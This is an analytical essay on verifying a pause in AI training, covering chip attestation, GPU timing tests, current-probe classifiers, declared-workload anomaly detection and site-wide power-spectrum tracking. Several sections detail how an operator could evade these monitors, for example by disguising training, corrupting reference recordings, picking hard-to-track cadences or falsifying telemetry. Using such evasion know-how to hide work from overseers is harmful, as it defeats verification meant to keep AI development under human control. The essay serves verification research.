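Confidential computing, which NVIDIA has offered since the H100, is meant to let customers run private work on someone else's machine. The chip encrypts data that leaves it and can produce an attestation, a signed report of the hardware and software that started up. NVIDIA reports that the mode barely slowed a large language model on its Blackwell Ultra chips.

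NVIDIA also has a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects telemetry from many sites. It became generally available in May 2026 at no charge, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). NVIDIA says an agent on the operator's server sends readings to a cloud service, which also checks cryptographically that the GPUs are intact. NVIDIA describes the service as opt-in, with the customer installing the software. It would be a good starting point for a verifier, but the signed evidence covers the state of the GPUs, not the readings. Those still come through a program on the operator's server, so an operator that wanted to cheat could presumably falsify them before they were sent.

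Confidential computing also partly conflicts with monitoring. When the mode is fully on, NVIDIA disables all performance counters, because an attacker could use them to work out secrets. "Performance counters" usually means detailed counters like those Wave needs, not basic readings such as temperature. Richer telemetry may reveal more about a developer's model or customers, so a protected read path would need to limit what the verifier can read.

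Attestation can also miss hidden work, because a report covers one virtual machine and the operator may be running another on the same hardware, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. In her example, a site has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 1% of this capacity goes to hidden work. The hidden work would reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in one proposed treaty, in a little over 100 days. In a two-week pause it would reach about 1.2 × 10²³.

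An attestation also describes only what was loaded at the start, and a flaw in the system could let someone change the software afterwards. Whoever holds the manufacturer's keys could in principle sign a valid report for a chip that does not exist. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit. For example, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct how the system works from scattered documents and its own experiments, and it filled some gaps with speculation.

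The operator also has the chips in its own building, so it can attack them physically. Monfared and colleagues cite low-cost attacks that have broken this kind of protection, and NVIDIA does not promise that its confidential mode will withstand advanced physical attacks.

In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that commercial designs will be secure enough for international agreements, because manufacturers develop them quickly and for lower-stakes uses, and buyers can't easily judge their security. Rival countries could instead design a security chip together, or each could supply one of a pair. With a pair, every output would pass through both chips, and the device would lock if the two disagreed.

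They would also have inspectors take finished devices apart. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices and inspectors examined a random one in every thousand, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

All this would apply to future chips. To check a pause on the chips developers have now, a verifier who does not trust the operator cannot rely on telemetry alone. The verifier could compare the telemetry with readings from its own electrical current probes, or use tests that work even when the server reports false data.

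### Timing tests for an untrusted machine

Monfared and colleagues have built tests of this sort for a verifier who can trust neither the server nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a calculation that nobody could have worked out in advance and times the answer. If another job is using the same parts of the chip, the answer should take longer to arrive.

Three of their tests use different calculations: a search for a number that solves a puzzle, a long chain of steps that the chip must do in order, and a search built on large matrix multiplications, which are also the main computation in AI models. The researchers ran the first two on a T4, an older and smaller GPU, and the third on an H100. In each test, running language models on the same chip delayed the answers, and larger models generally delayed them more.

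In the fourth test, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs the data. Answers took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the server's ordinary memory instead. When the researchers loaded a model with 72 billion weights, some of the data had to be moved out to make room, and the answers became noticeably slower.

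The search-based tests need many repetitions because a chip may find a solution early or late by luck. The solution times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of n times has a relative error of about 1/√n. A verifier who wants to detect a 10% delay at two standard errors therefore needs 400 answers. Running such puzzles continuously uses power and slows the customers' work. The memory test uses little power but takes up most of the chip's memory.

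The main weakness for checking a pause is that every competing job in these experiments was an AI model answering requests. The tests measure how busy a chip is, and there's no evidence yet that they can distinguish training from answering requests. The researchers have not set thresholds or measured error rates. They also describe a way to identify the GPU model that produced an answer, but not the individual chip, so a correct answer doesn't prove which chip did the work.

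The tests seem better suited to checking a claim that a cluster is idle than a claim that it is serving customers. An idle chip should respond at full speed every time, so a large delay would need an explanation. Serving customers causes delays of its own, and the verifier would have to know how much delay to expect from it.

### A paused run that stays in memory

A training run paused in memory should appear in the counters as an idle chip whose memory is full. An inference server waiting for its next request looks much the same, because serving programs often reserve most of a GPU's memory in advance.

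No published experiment seems to have tested a paused run separately from an idle chip. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 34 runs of idle GPUs and counted them as non-AI work, but they had no category for a chip with a paused run still in memory. It is hard to predict how their classifier would label such a chip, because in the first stage high memory use counts towards machine learning and inactivity counts against it, and the second stage ignores the absolute amount of memory.

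The missing category matters little for deciding whether a chip is training now, because a chip that stays inactive all day makes no optimizer updates, whatever its memory holds. The category matters more for judging how soon the run could resume.

The memory test of Monfared and colleagues fills 60 GB of an 80 GB chip, which can leave enough room for a paused run to stay in memory. At the 16 bytes per weight given in the Acme study, a run with 70 billion weights needs about 1.1 TB. On a cluster of 256 chips, the 20 GB left free on each chip adds up to 5.1 TB, more than four times what the run needs. To force the run out, the verifier would have to fill nearly all the memory on every chip, which is practical only if the whole cluster is idle. Even then, the operator could keep a checkpoint in storage. Reading back a 980 GB checkpoint would take about ten seconds at 100 GB/s, the speed planned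 for the SAKURAONE cluster's storage.

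## Experiments with current probes that the inspector controls

An inspector who does not trust the operator's software can measure the electricity flowing into the chip. In the autumn of 2026, two experiments did this with a coil clamped round a GPU's supply cable. On a single chip, the readings distinguished training from serving very well.

The instrument, a Rogowski coil, is a flexible loop that closes round the cable without touching the metal inside. Current in the cable creates a magnetic field, and when the current changes, the changing field induces a voltage in the coil:

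voltage = M × change in current per second

M is a constant that depends on the coil. Electronics add up the voltage over time to recover the current, and the inspector's own recorder stores it. The operator controls every program on the server but can alter the recording only by changing what the chip does or by tampering with the equipment, which neither experiment tested.

A steady current induces no voltage in the coil, so the coil cannot measure how much current a chip draws on average. The probe in these experiments responded only to changes faster than about 34 cycles a second, so it could not directly follow the one-second cycle of training. But a working chip's current also fluctuates at much higher frequencies, and the software tracks the strength of these fluctuations, which rises and falls with each phase of the work.

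### Seventeen language models on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded an NVIDIA H200 for five seconds at a time. They took nearly ten million readings a second, so each recording contains about 49 million readings, whereas telemetry at one reading a second would provide five in the same time.

The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 680 cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each run in four ways: serving, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that processes several batches before each update. The other 250 cover 25 non-AI states, such as sorting numbers and idling. Software reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which describe how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies. None of the 30 numbers depends on the signal's absolute strength.

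Their classifier is a two-stage random forest, like Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier. It was 97% accurate on language models left out of its training data, compared with 55% for labelling every recording as training.

An inspector could use a slower, much cheaper recorder than Gargiulo and Kulp did. When they kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still 94.6%. Almost all of the signal from AI work lay below 20 kHz, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz.

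The serving recordings are less realistic than the training ones. The models processed 512-token texts, one batch after another, and never generated an answer. This resembles prefill but leaves out decode, where a real chatbot also spends much of its time. The comparison with training is still strict, because the batches were the same size in both.

### Why the optimizer update stands out

During the forward and backward passes, the chip is busy with large matrix multiplications, which need about 2,000 operations for every byte moved in the earlier example of 4,000 tokens. The optimizer update needs hardly any arithmetic. At the 16 bytes per weight given in the Acme study, the chip reads 14 bytes of gradient and optimizer state for each weight and writes back 14 bytes of new state and new weight. A common update rule does perhaps a dozen operations with them:

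12 / 28 ≈ 0.4 operations per byte

The arithmetic units therefore spend most of the update waiting for memory, and the current fluctuates less. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the update appears as a short drop in the fluctuations, and those that remain are mostly at low frequencies. Their recordings of serving show no similar drop. But memory speed also limits decode, so the drop might stand out less against decode than against the prefill-like work they recorded.

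They then tried four kinds of disguise on all seventeen models, which produced another 680 recordings. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals that reflect differences between the models.

| Kind of training | Detection rate, classifier trained only on ordinary work | Detection rate, classifier also trained on the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% |
| Altered update | 100% | 100% |
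| Slowed training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Full training mixed with serving | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA mixed with serving | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| LoRA mixed with serving, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA mixed with serving was the hardest to detect, as it was for Rahman and Tajdari. The update takes up only about 1% of the recording, so it barely changes numbers calculated over the whole five seconds. The added rule instead looks for the quietest 20 milliseconds and measures the depth of the dip:

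depth = 1 − (strength in the quietest 20 ms / median strength)

In these disguised runs the typical depth was 0.68, meaning the fluctuations fell to about a third of their usual strength. The rule also requires most of the remaining signal to lie below 10 kHz, because a chip that briefly goes idle also becomes quiet, but its noise is mostly at high frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their own recordings. When they set it on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, it added a few.

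Disguising the training reduced its speed by between 28% and 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, depending on the method and the model. Over a two-week pause, an operator losing 69% would still complete the equivalent of 4.3 days of normal training, and one losing 28% would complete ten days. That slowdown is a serious drawback for a company competing on cost, but perhaps acceptable to a company or government that badly wants to keep training.

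The update may be harder to find in a large run. Updating 8 billion weights on one H200 moves 224 GB, which takes about 47 milliseconds at the chip's memory speed of 4.8 TB/s. If a run divides the update of a 70-billion-weight model evenly among 256 chips, each chip moves only 7.7 GB, which takes 1.6 milliseconds. A rule that averages over 20 milliseconds could easily miss an update that short. The chips in such a run also wait for one another while they exchange gradients, which should leave a different gap in the current, but a single-chip experiment cannot show how clear that gap would be.

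### Checking for the declared work instead

A classifier that looks for training must detect it even under disguises its designers did not think of. Scher and Thiergart proposed a way around this problem in 2024. While the operator runs its permitted work, inspectors with temporary access to the code confirm what is running and record the chip's readings. After that, they can work without the code, comparing new readings with the recording and investigating if the two stop matching. An operator hiding training would have to make it resemble one particular job, which is harder than making it look unlike training in general.

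The idea is older than proposals for AI treaties. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) wanted to help supercomputer centres notice misuse, such as a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a publicly funded machine. They put one sensor on the power supply to a rack of 36 computers and learned the power patterns of twelve scientific programs. At best, they detected 95% of a program's runs, and 97% of their identifications of that program were correct.

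In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues tried a similar method with meters between an IBM server and the wall socket. They scored 98% on programs that always ran in the same configuration and 85% on versions that varied the number of parallel processes. A recording may therefore stop matching honest work when the operator changes how the work is divided among processes. Neither group tested its method against someone trying to evade it.

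*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the first such test on AI work. The experiment also used a Rogowski coil on one H200, and recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. In most runs the chip trained or served a small language model, and in the rest it did non-AI work or stood idle. The detector, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits its example recordings at random. A recording unlike the others ends up alone after only a few splits and gets a high anomaly score.

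Kimpson gave the detector examples of only decode, prefill and idle, the three kinds of work that the imagined operator had declared. Kimpson then used separate recordings of decode and idle to set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of their five-second windows exceeded. The two sets of recordings together form the reference recording, which contained no training. The detector still flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows under every kind of disguise in the experiment. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

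For continuous monitoring, Kimpson raised an alarm only when three of five successive windows were suspicious. The test day included 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with serving, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The evidence on training that ran alongside serving is limited to three runs, all recorded while the method was still in development.

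The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all except 28 minutes of that time. Those 28 minutes, or 0.475 hours, of decode produced no alarm. If false alarms occur at random F times an hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−0.475F), which falls to 5% when

F = 3.0 / 0.475 ≈ 6.3 per hour

The true rate during serving could therefore be anywhere from zero to about six alarms an hour. Even at the observed rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour.

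### How a reference recording fails

The check depends on what the inspectors recorded. Kimpson deliberately introduced several kinds of error into the reference and found that some were obvious and others were undetectable.

| Reference recording | Hidden training | Permitted work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm | None |
| Decode only | Detected, but usually when the alarm was already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
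| Decode only as examples, with idle added when setting the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Complete, but with some training included when setting the threshold | Hardest run missed completely | Fewer windows flagged than before | Silent |

In the second row, nobody has cheated, but the inspectors forgot to record an idle chip, so the monitor raises an alarm almost every time the chip is idle. The inspectors would notice this at once and could fix it.

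The mistake in the third row is smaller but has worse consequences. The detector was fitted without idle recordings, so it gives them very high scores. Idle recordings are also used to set the threshold, so they raise it from 0.569 to 0.786. Recordings of training score below the new threshold, so the detector does not flag them.

An operator could cause the failure in the last row by training while the inspectors record. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to 28 minutes of permitted work was enough. The threshold is the score that 5% of the windows exceed, so once training makes up 5% of them, the threshold lies among the training scores. A different silent failure occurred when training made up 7% of the detector's examples. The check then no longer flagged any full fine-tuning, though it still flagged LoRA.

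Two weeks without an alarm may therefore mean that no training took place or that the monitor does not work. To find out which, the inspector needs a positive control, a job known to be training that should set off the alarm. In Kimpson's experiment, the working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training. The monitor with the misplaced idle recording flagged 0.17% of them, so a single test would have exposed the fault.

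Ordinary training is too easy to detect to show whether an operator has corrupted the reference. When the recordings used to set the threshold included 90 seconds of training, the check still flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed the hardest hidden run entirely. A positive control has to resemble permitted work as closely as hidden training would, so inspectors would need to produce disguised training themselves, even though the detector doesn't need it to learn. The terms of a pause would also have to allow the control, because it is real training.

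Kimpson likens the reference to the template in nuclear warhead inspections, a warhead that inspectors believe to be genuine and compare others with. Proving that the template is genuine is difficult, and the equivalent problem here is making sure that the operator cannot train during the recording. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the declared work on the inspector's own hardware, which removes that opportunity. But the recording then has to match the operator's chips closely enough, and someone might have tampered with the hardware before the inspector received it.

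### What an alarm means

An alarm from Kimpson's check means that the chip did something the operator had not declared, but not necessarily that it was training. Hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the score cannot be used to distinguish them. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. A new version of the operator's serving software might do the same if its current looked different and nobody had told the inspectors. The check also flagged a run that calculated every update and then discarded it, which leaves the model unchanged.

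The alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, and the operator may have a good explanation. Such an alarm is suitable when the operator has promised that a site will only serve models, because any undeclared work is then worth asking about.

The check is much less suited to OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI said that smaller training runs would continue, so the reference recording would have to include them. The result with 7% training suggests that the check would then also accept forbidden runs of the same kind. To enforce a limit on size, the inspector would still have to find out how long each run lasted and how many chips it used.

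### Both methods on the same recordings

Kimpson also trained classifiers using Gargiulo and Kulp's design and tested them on the same chip. In the hardest hidden run in the table, training and serving ran side by side.

| Detector | Examples it learned from | Detection of the hardest hidden run | False-alarm rate on decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared-work check | Permitted work | 100% | 0.6% |
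| Classifier | Permitted work, training, other disguises, non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% |
| Classifier without disguises | Permitted work, training, non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% |
| Classifier trained on separate recordings | Recordings that follow Gargiulo and Kulp's design | 0.6% | 0% |

The first two detectors did almost equally well, except that the classifier caught only 76% of one other disguised run. The classifier also had an unusual advantage, because its examples came from the same chip it was monitoring. The detector in the last row had that advantage too, but it had not learned this operator's workloads, and it missed nearly all of the hidden training. Whether a detector has learned the site's permitted work seems to matter more than which kind of detector the inspector chooses.

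Kimpson then rebuilt the two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. The classifier trained on disguised workloads detected all three runs in which training and serving ran side by side, but it also labelled every window of declared prefill as training. The classifier trained only on ordinary workloads labelled 2.4% of prefill as training but missed one of the three runs completely.

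One possible reason is that the disguised recordings mix training with work that resembles prefill, so the classifier may have learned to flag such work. Differences in equipment may also have contributed, since Kimpson's version of the method was only 91% accurate on the original recordings, while Gargiulo and Kulp reported 97%. An inspector using this classifier at a real site would raise alarms whenever a model read a prompt.

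The declared-work check also flags 100% of prefill if inspectors leave prefill out of the reference. But the remedy is clear, because inspectors know from the start that they must record every kind of permitted work. With a classifier built elsewhere, they would first have to discover which permitted jobs it gets wrong.

### Idle chips and changes from day to day

In Kimpson's recordings, the current varied more when the chip was idle than during decode. The check flagged 9% of the idle windows from one day but only 0.1% of those from the day before. The more variable idle recording scored higher than decode and was one of the two recordings that set the threshold, so small changes in an idle chip's current determined how sensitive the monitor was to training hidden in serving.

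Some of this drift may come from the recorder. Gargiulo and Kulp found that high-frequency noise and a 500 kHz tone dominate an idle H200's current. Kimpson took about 200,000 readings a second, which can represent frequencies only up to 100 kHz, and did not filter out higher ones. Those higher frequencies appear in the recording as false lower ones, so a 500 kHz tone would show up at about 99 kHz. The false signal adds at most 0.32% to the real one in recordings of training, but in idle recordings it could be up to 13 times as strong as the real one. A filter might make idle recordings much more stable, though Kimpson did not test one.

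Decode was steadier, and over five days the check flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, each the first in its run. This low rate depended on having reference recordings from several days. With references made from four minutes of a single run, the check flagged 29% of decode from other days and 11% of the rest of the same run. For a pause that lasts only two weeks, inspectors would want to make most of their recordings before it starts.

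The coil cannot measure a steady current, so it also misses the clearest sign of an idle chip, low average power. An ordinary power meter beside the coil would measure that, so inspectors should not need to interpret the chip's noise to confirm that it is idle. Neither probe experiment made separate recordings of a paused run held in memory.

### From one card to a cluster

Kimpson's model has 168 million weights, about 1/400 as many as a 70-billion-weight model. The imagined operator declared only three kinds of work, whereas a commercial service may run dozens of models under changing load and update its software every few weeks. Inspectors would have to record each new kind of work, and nobody has measured how quickly the reference would grow or whether the check would still recognize training with so many patterns to compare.

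The hardest hidden run scored at least 0.658, only slightly above the 0.641 that the threshold could have reached with a different choice from the same threshold recordings. More varied permitted work could close that gap. Kimpson also did not let the evader adapt to the detector, and did not test LoRA mixed with serving, the disguise on which both earlier classifiers had performed worst.

The H200 in both experiments is a plug-in card with its own supply cable, where the inspector can clamp the coil. In most large training clusters, the chips sit together on a board inside the server, with no separate cable to clamp. Baker and colleagues note that precise readings from individual chips may require a redesigned server, with a sensor between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. A meter on the cable to each server would be much simpler, but it would measure the combined current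 of eight chips, the fans and the processors.

Inspectors could reduce the number of probes by sampling. If 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips were training, 30 randomly placed probes would have a

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

chance of covering at least one of them. If only 100 were training, the chance would fall to 26%. But the operator could see which chips had probes and train on the others. The inspectors would have to hide the choice, for instance by fitting identical sealed boxes to every server and putting probes in only some of them.

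Operators also have a legitimate reason to object to the probes, which could expose details of their models. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical measurements of chips to recover a model's structure and weights. An inspector could offer to record at a lower rate, since the work could be identified almost as well from 38,000 readings a second as from ten million. No one has tested how much less such a recording would reveal about the model. Baker and colleagues suggest examining the recordings only on site, under the operator's supervision, and letting the operator take apart a random sample of the devices.

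Kimpson and colleagues expect that real agreements will rarely give inspectors access this close to the chips. They therefore studied meters further up the power supply, which take about a millionth as many readings and measure many machines at once.

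## Simulations of a power meter for the whole site

A single meter on a site's main power supply would cover every accelerator in the building, including any that the operator had left off its inventory. Inspectors could clamp it round an input cable and seal it without opening a server. But it would record only the site's total power, perhaps ten times a second. Kimpson and colleagues studied whether that total is enough to tell training from serving. They had no recordings from such a meter, so they simulated them, and every detection rate in their study is for a simulated site.

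### A line in the spectrum

The training half of the simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of how AI sites might disturb the grid. In its model, power falls by about 30% at the end of each iteration, when the accelerators exchange gradients. The cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, depending on the run.

A spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. A run that repeats 0.9 times a second appears in the spectrum as a narrow peak, or line, at 0.9 Hz.

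Ko and Zhu had no model of serving, so Kimpson and colleagues built one. It has a steady load at half of peak power, random variation spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz from decode, and occasional short pulses from prefill. They made the variation large to give the detector a hard test. At the frequencies where they looked for signs of training, simulated serving varies more in total than training does, but no single frequency stands out.

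Each simulated site gives 90% of its peak power to one main job, which is either training or serving. The other 10% always goes to four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs. The detector therefore has to distinguish a site with one large training run from a site that mostly serves and trains a little. This is closer to OpenAI's August pause, which allowed smaller runs, than to a promise to stop all training. A verifier cannot tell from the line alone how much computation a run has used, and would also need the site's total energy.

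### Following a line that moves

In real runs, small random differences between iterations blur the line but don't move its centre. Longer slowdowns, such as those from an overheating chip, do move it. If a run slows by 20%, a line at 1 Hz moves to 0.8 Hz. In a test that adds up five minutes of signal at each fixed frequency, the line is then smeared across many frequencies.

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from passive sonar, which listens for sounds such as a ship's engine, and from searches for gravitational waves. Their tracker cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame it calculates the power in 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and then the contrast of each bin:

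L = ln (power in the bin / median power of the 23 bins in that frame)

A bin at the median has a contrast of 0, and a bin at 7.4 times the median has a contrast of 2. Dividing by the median keeps a general rise in activity, such as an hour of heavy customer use, from looking like a line.

The tracker then looks for the best path through the frames, taking one bin from each. The score of a path is

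V = (1/N) × (sum of L along the path − λ × number of bins moved)

where N is the number of frames and λ, the penalty for moving by one bin, is 1. Suppose a line has a contrast of 2 in every frame and drifts by nine bins, or 0.56 Hz, over the five minutes. Its score is 2 − 9/36 = 1.75. Noise also has high bins, but they are scattered, so a path that jumps between them loses much of what it gains.

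There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the software can find the best one exactly with the Viterbi algorithm, which stores only the best path to each bin as it moves from frame to frame.

The tracker finds a best path in any recording, even one with no line, so an alarm requires a score above a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, so that 1% of recordings without the main training run would exceed it. One example recording of serving scored 0.73.

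### Detection when the operator does not hide

The tracker detected every undisguised run when the line typically wandered by up to 0.4 Hz. It detected 99% of them when the line typically wandered by 0.8 Hz, and 96% when it wandered by 1.5 Hz, a distance greater than the whole width of the band the tracker searches.

The simplest alternative is to look for the highest peak at a fixed frequency. That test detected 98% of runs whose line stayed at one frequency, but only 59% when the line wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. Another standard test, which requires the cycle to stay in step for the whole recording, never detected more than 3%. Since overheating and congestion can slow real runs by tens of percent, fixed-frequency tests would probably fail under ordinary conditions.

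These rates come from 200 simulated recordings of each kind. The 1% false-alarm rate means that two recordings out of 200 exceeded the threshold, so the true rate for the same simulated sites could plausibly be 2% or 3%.

Kimpson and colleagues also calculated that a nearly ideal test, given the average spectrum of both kinds of site in advance, would detect every run. A verifier would not have those spectra, but the result suggests that five minutes of total power contain enough information to detect a run if real sites resemble the simulated ones.

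### The slowest meter that works

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second.

Averaging matters because it can erase the cycle. If an iteration lasts exactly one second and the meter averages over one second, every reading contains one complete cycle, with the same mixture of high and low power. The readings are then all alike. In general, averaging over τ seconds multiplies a swing at frequency f by

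| sin(πfτ) / (πfτ) |

Averaging a 1 Hz cycle over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, and averaging it over one second leaves none. For a 0.9 Hz cycle, one-second averaging leaves 11%. In the simulations, detection fell from 94% with half-second averages to 32% with one-second averages, even though the meter still reported 20 times a second.

At two readings a second, a 1.3 Hz cycle appears at 0.7 Hz, but the tracker found such false lines as easily as true ones. A meter with a sharp filter to prevent false lines would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

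Billing meters measure voltage and current thousands of times a second but usually log only the energy used in each 15 minutes (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). Those readings are too infrequent for a verifier, who would need a different meter or one set to keep more detail, though not an unusual one.

The equipment between the accelerators and the meter can also weaken the line. Detection fell by at most two percentage points when the simulated supply removed half of the swing near the run's frequency, but it fell to between 45% and 63% when the supply removed 90% or more of the swing near the middle of the band.

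### What disguise costs

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise, at 46 settings in total. The tracker still detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. Only one kind of disguise, which they tested in two forms, hid more than a quarter of the five-minute windows.

| | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows missed | 55% | 73% |
| Loss of processing speed | None | None expected |
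| Extra computation to reach the same loss | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

The "loss" is the model's remaining error on its training text. Both forms let the chips process text at full speed, but the model learns less from each token, so the operator has to train for longer. The second form is better for the operator because it hides more and wastes less.

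An operator that needs 93% more computation would get

14 / 1.93 ≈ 7.3 days

of normal progress out of a two-week pause. Kimpson and colleagues call this expensive, and it would be for a company paying for a long run. But an operator that had promised to make no progress at all might consider a week's worth a good result.

The extra computation each form requires is also uncertain for large models. The researchers measured it by training a model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens of text. When they retuned the training settings in the operator's favour, the extra computation for the second form fell from 93% to 81%. A standard formula had predicted 163% extra computation for the first form, but the researchers measured 267%, so the formula is a poor basis for extrapolating to a model thousands of times larger.

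A better detector helps only a little. A version that adds up the evidence from all possible paths, instead of choosing the best one, caught 36% of windows under the second form, compared with 28% for the ordinary tracker on the same recordings.

### Adding up a day of evidence

The tracker caught 87% of runs within a day even though it missed 73% of windows, because a day contains 288 windows. The verifier cannot simply wait for one alarm, however. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a site that never trained would produce about three alarms a day, and the chance of at least one would be

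1 − 0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 94%

Kimpson and colleagues instead give each window a weight and multiply the weights together. They compare the window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows that lack the main training run. If p is the share of those windows that score at least as high, the weight is

e = 1 / (2√p)

A window in the top 1% gets a weight of 5, and one in the middle gets 0.71. A window that ranks above all 5,000 gets about 35. The verifier raises an alarm when the product of the weights passes 1,000, so two weights of 35 in a row would be enough. About five windows from the middle cancel a weight of 5, so one unusual window does little harm.

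If the site is not training, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average weight is

∫₀¹ 1/(2√p) dp = 1

The product then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the game lasts. The verifier can therefore check the product after every window and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days without the main run, the rule raised three false alarms, close to the average of two that the limit allows.

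Watching for longer would not catch many of the remaining runs. Of the 200 simulated runs that used the second form, 25 had weights that did not grow on average, so their product would probably never reach 1,000, even over a two-week pause. Kimpson and colleagues chose the runs' iteration cadences at random, and the tracker handles some cadences much worse than others. An operator that knew this could choose one of those cadences and might escape detection more often than the 13% in the table.

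The gambler's argument also relies on errors in different windows being independent. Suppose that a pump or fan at a serving site has a faint regular cycle, which puts every window at the edge of the top 5%. Each window then gets a weight of 2.2, and the product passes 1,000 after nine windows, or 45 minutes, so this small but persistent error is certain to cause a false alarm.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from recordings of the same site taken when it is known not to be training. This would help with the pump, but the verifier would again need a reference recording that the operator had not corrupted.

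### Other work with a regular cycle

An alarm from the tracker means something at the site repeats regularly. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether more elaborate classifiers could identify it. They simulated five loads that did not involve training a model, including a repeating non-AI calculation, a power controller that switches up and down, and a serving system that receives requests in regular waves. All three classifiers labelled each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

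These results partly follow from the simulation's design. For example, it represented the non-AI calculation by a training trace with gentler changes between its phases. But the underlying problem is real. A meter records only power, so if two loads produce the same power trace, no detector can distinguish them by that trace, however fast the meter samples.

Some ordinary serving may have a cycle that could be mistaken for training. A group of servers that does only prefill can develop a regular cycle under steady demand, and so can servers that process large batches of documents or test questions. Since OpenAI's August pause did not cover evaluations, a verifier at one of its sites should have expected some periodic work. The job records could help explain an alarm.

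The chips themselves can also produce a line in the power spectrum. Kimpson and colleagues found one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz in measurements of a real A100. The card's power controller caused it, and it appeared only when the load varied. At a large site these swings should mostly cancel, because the cards' controllers are not synchronized.

Gravitational-wave researchers list the frequencies at which their own instruments produce spectral lines, and ignore any signal that matches one. A verifier could make a similar list for each site, but would need access to the hardware to do so, and would miss a training run that happened to repeat at a listed frequency.

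### Training that the tracker would miss

If a battery completely absorbed a run's power swings, the site meter would miss the run. But the battery has to charge and discharge once per iteration, so a second meter on the battery's connection would record the missing line. If every rack had a battery, the inspectors would need many such meters.

The tracker also depends on the accelerators working in step. Kimpson and colleagues did not test it on training in which the accelerators never synchronize, or on runs whose cadence lies outside the band. In low-communication training, the accelerators within each group work in step, but each group has its own timing, so the site meter might record several weak lines instead of one strong one. According to Parshall, no one has published power measurements of such a run.

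The study hardly covers the more ordinary case of a smaller training run alongside a lot of serving. In one set of tests, the tracker still detected every run when the main run's share fell to 20% of the site's peak power, but the rest of the site was running other training and fine-tuning jobs, not serving.

A rough calculation shows why serving could make a difference. With the study's settings, a training run and a serving load of equal size would produce a line about four times as strong as the serving noise in the same bin. The strength of the line grows with the square of the run's size. If a tenth of the site trains and the rest serves, the ratio is

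4 × (0.1 / 0.9)² ≈ 0.05

and the line is lost in the noise. However, this treats all the serving as one job whose power rises and falls together. Suppose instead that 9,000 accelerators serve 1,125 independent copies of a model. Most of their variation cancels, the ratio is 1,125 times higher, or about 56, and the line is easy to find. Whether the meter could detect the smaller run thus depends on how synchronized serving really is, and the study's serving model is its least certain part.

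### Measurements from real sites

Ko and Zhu's training model has some support. They found that their simulated traces qualitatively matched published ones, though the main frequencies differed. Researchers at AWS and Meta also told them that the behaviour agreed with their experience. Kimpson and colleagues did not check their serving model against measured traces.

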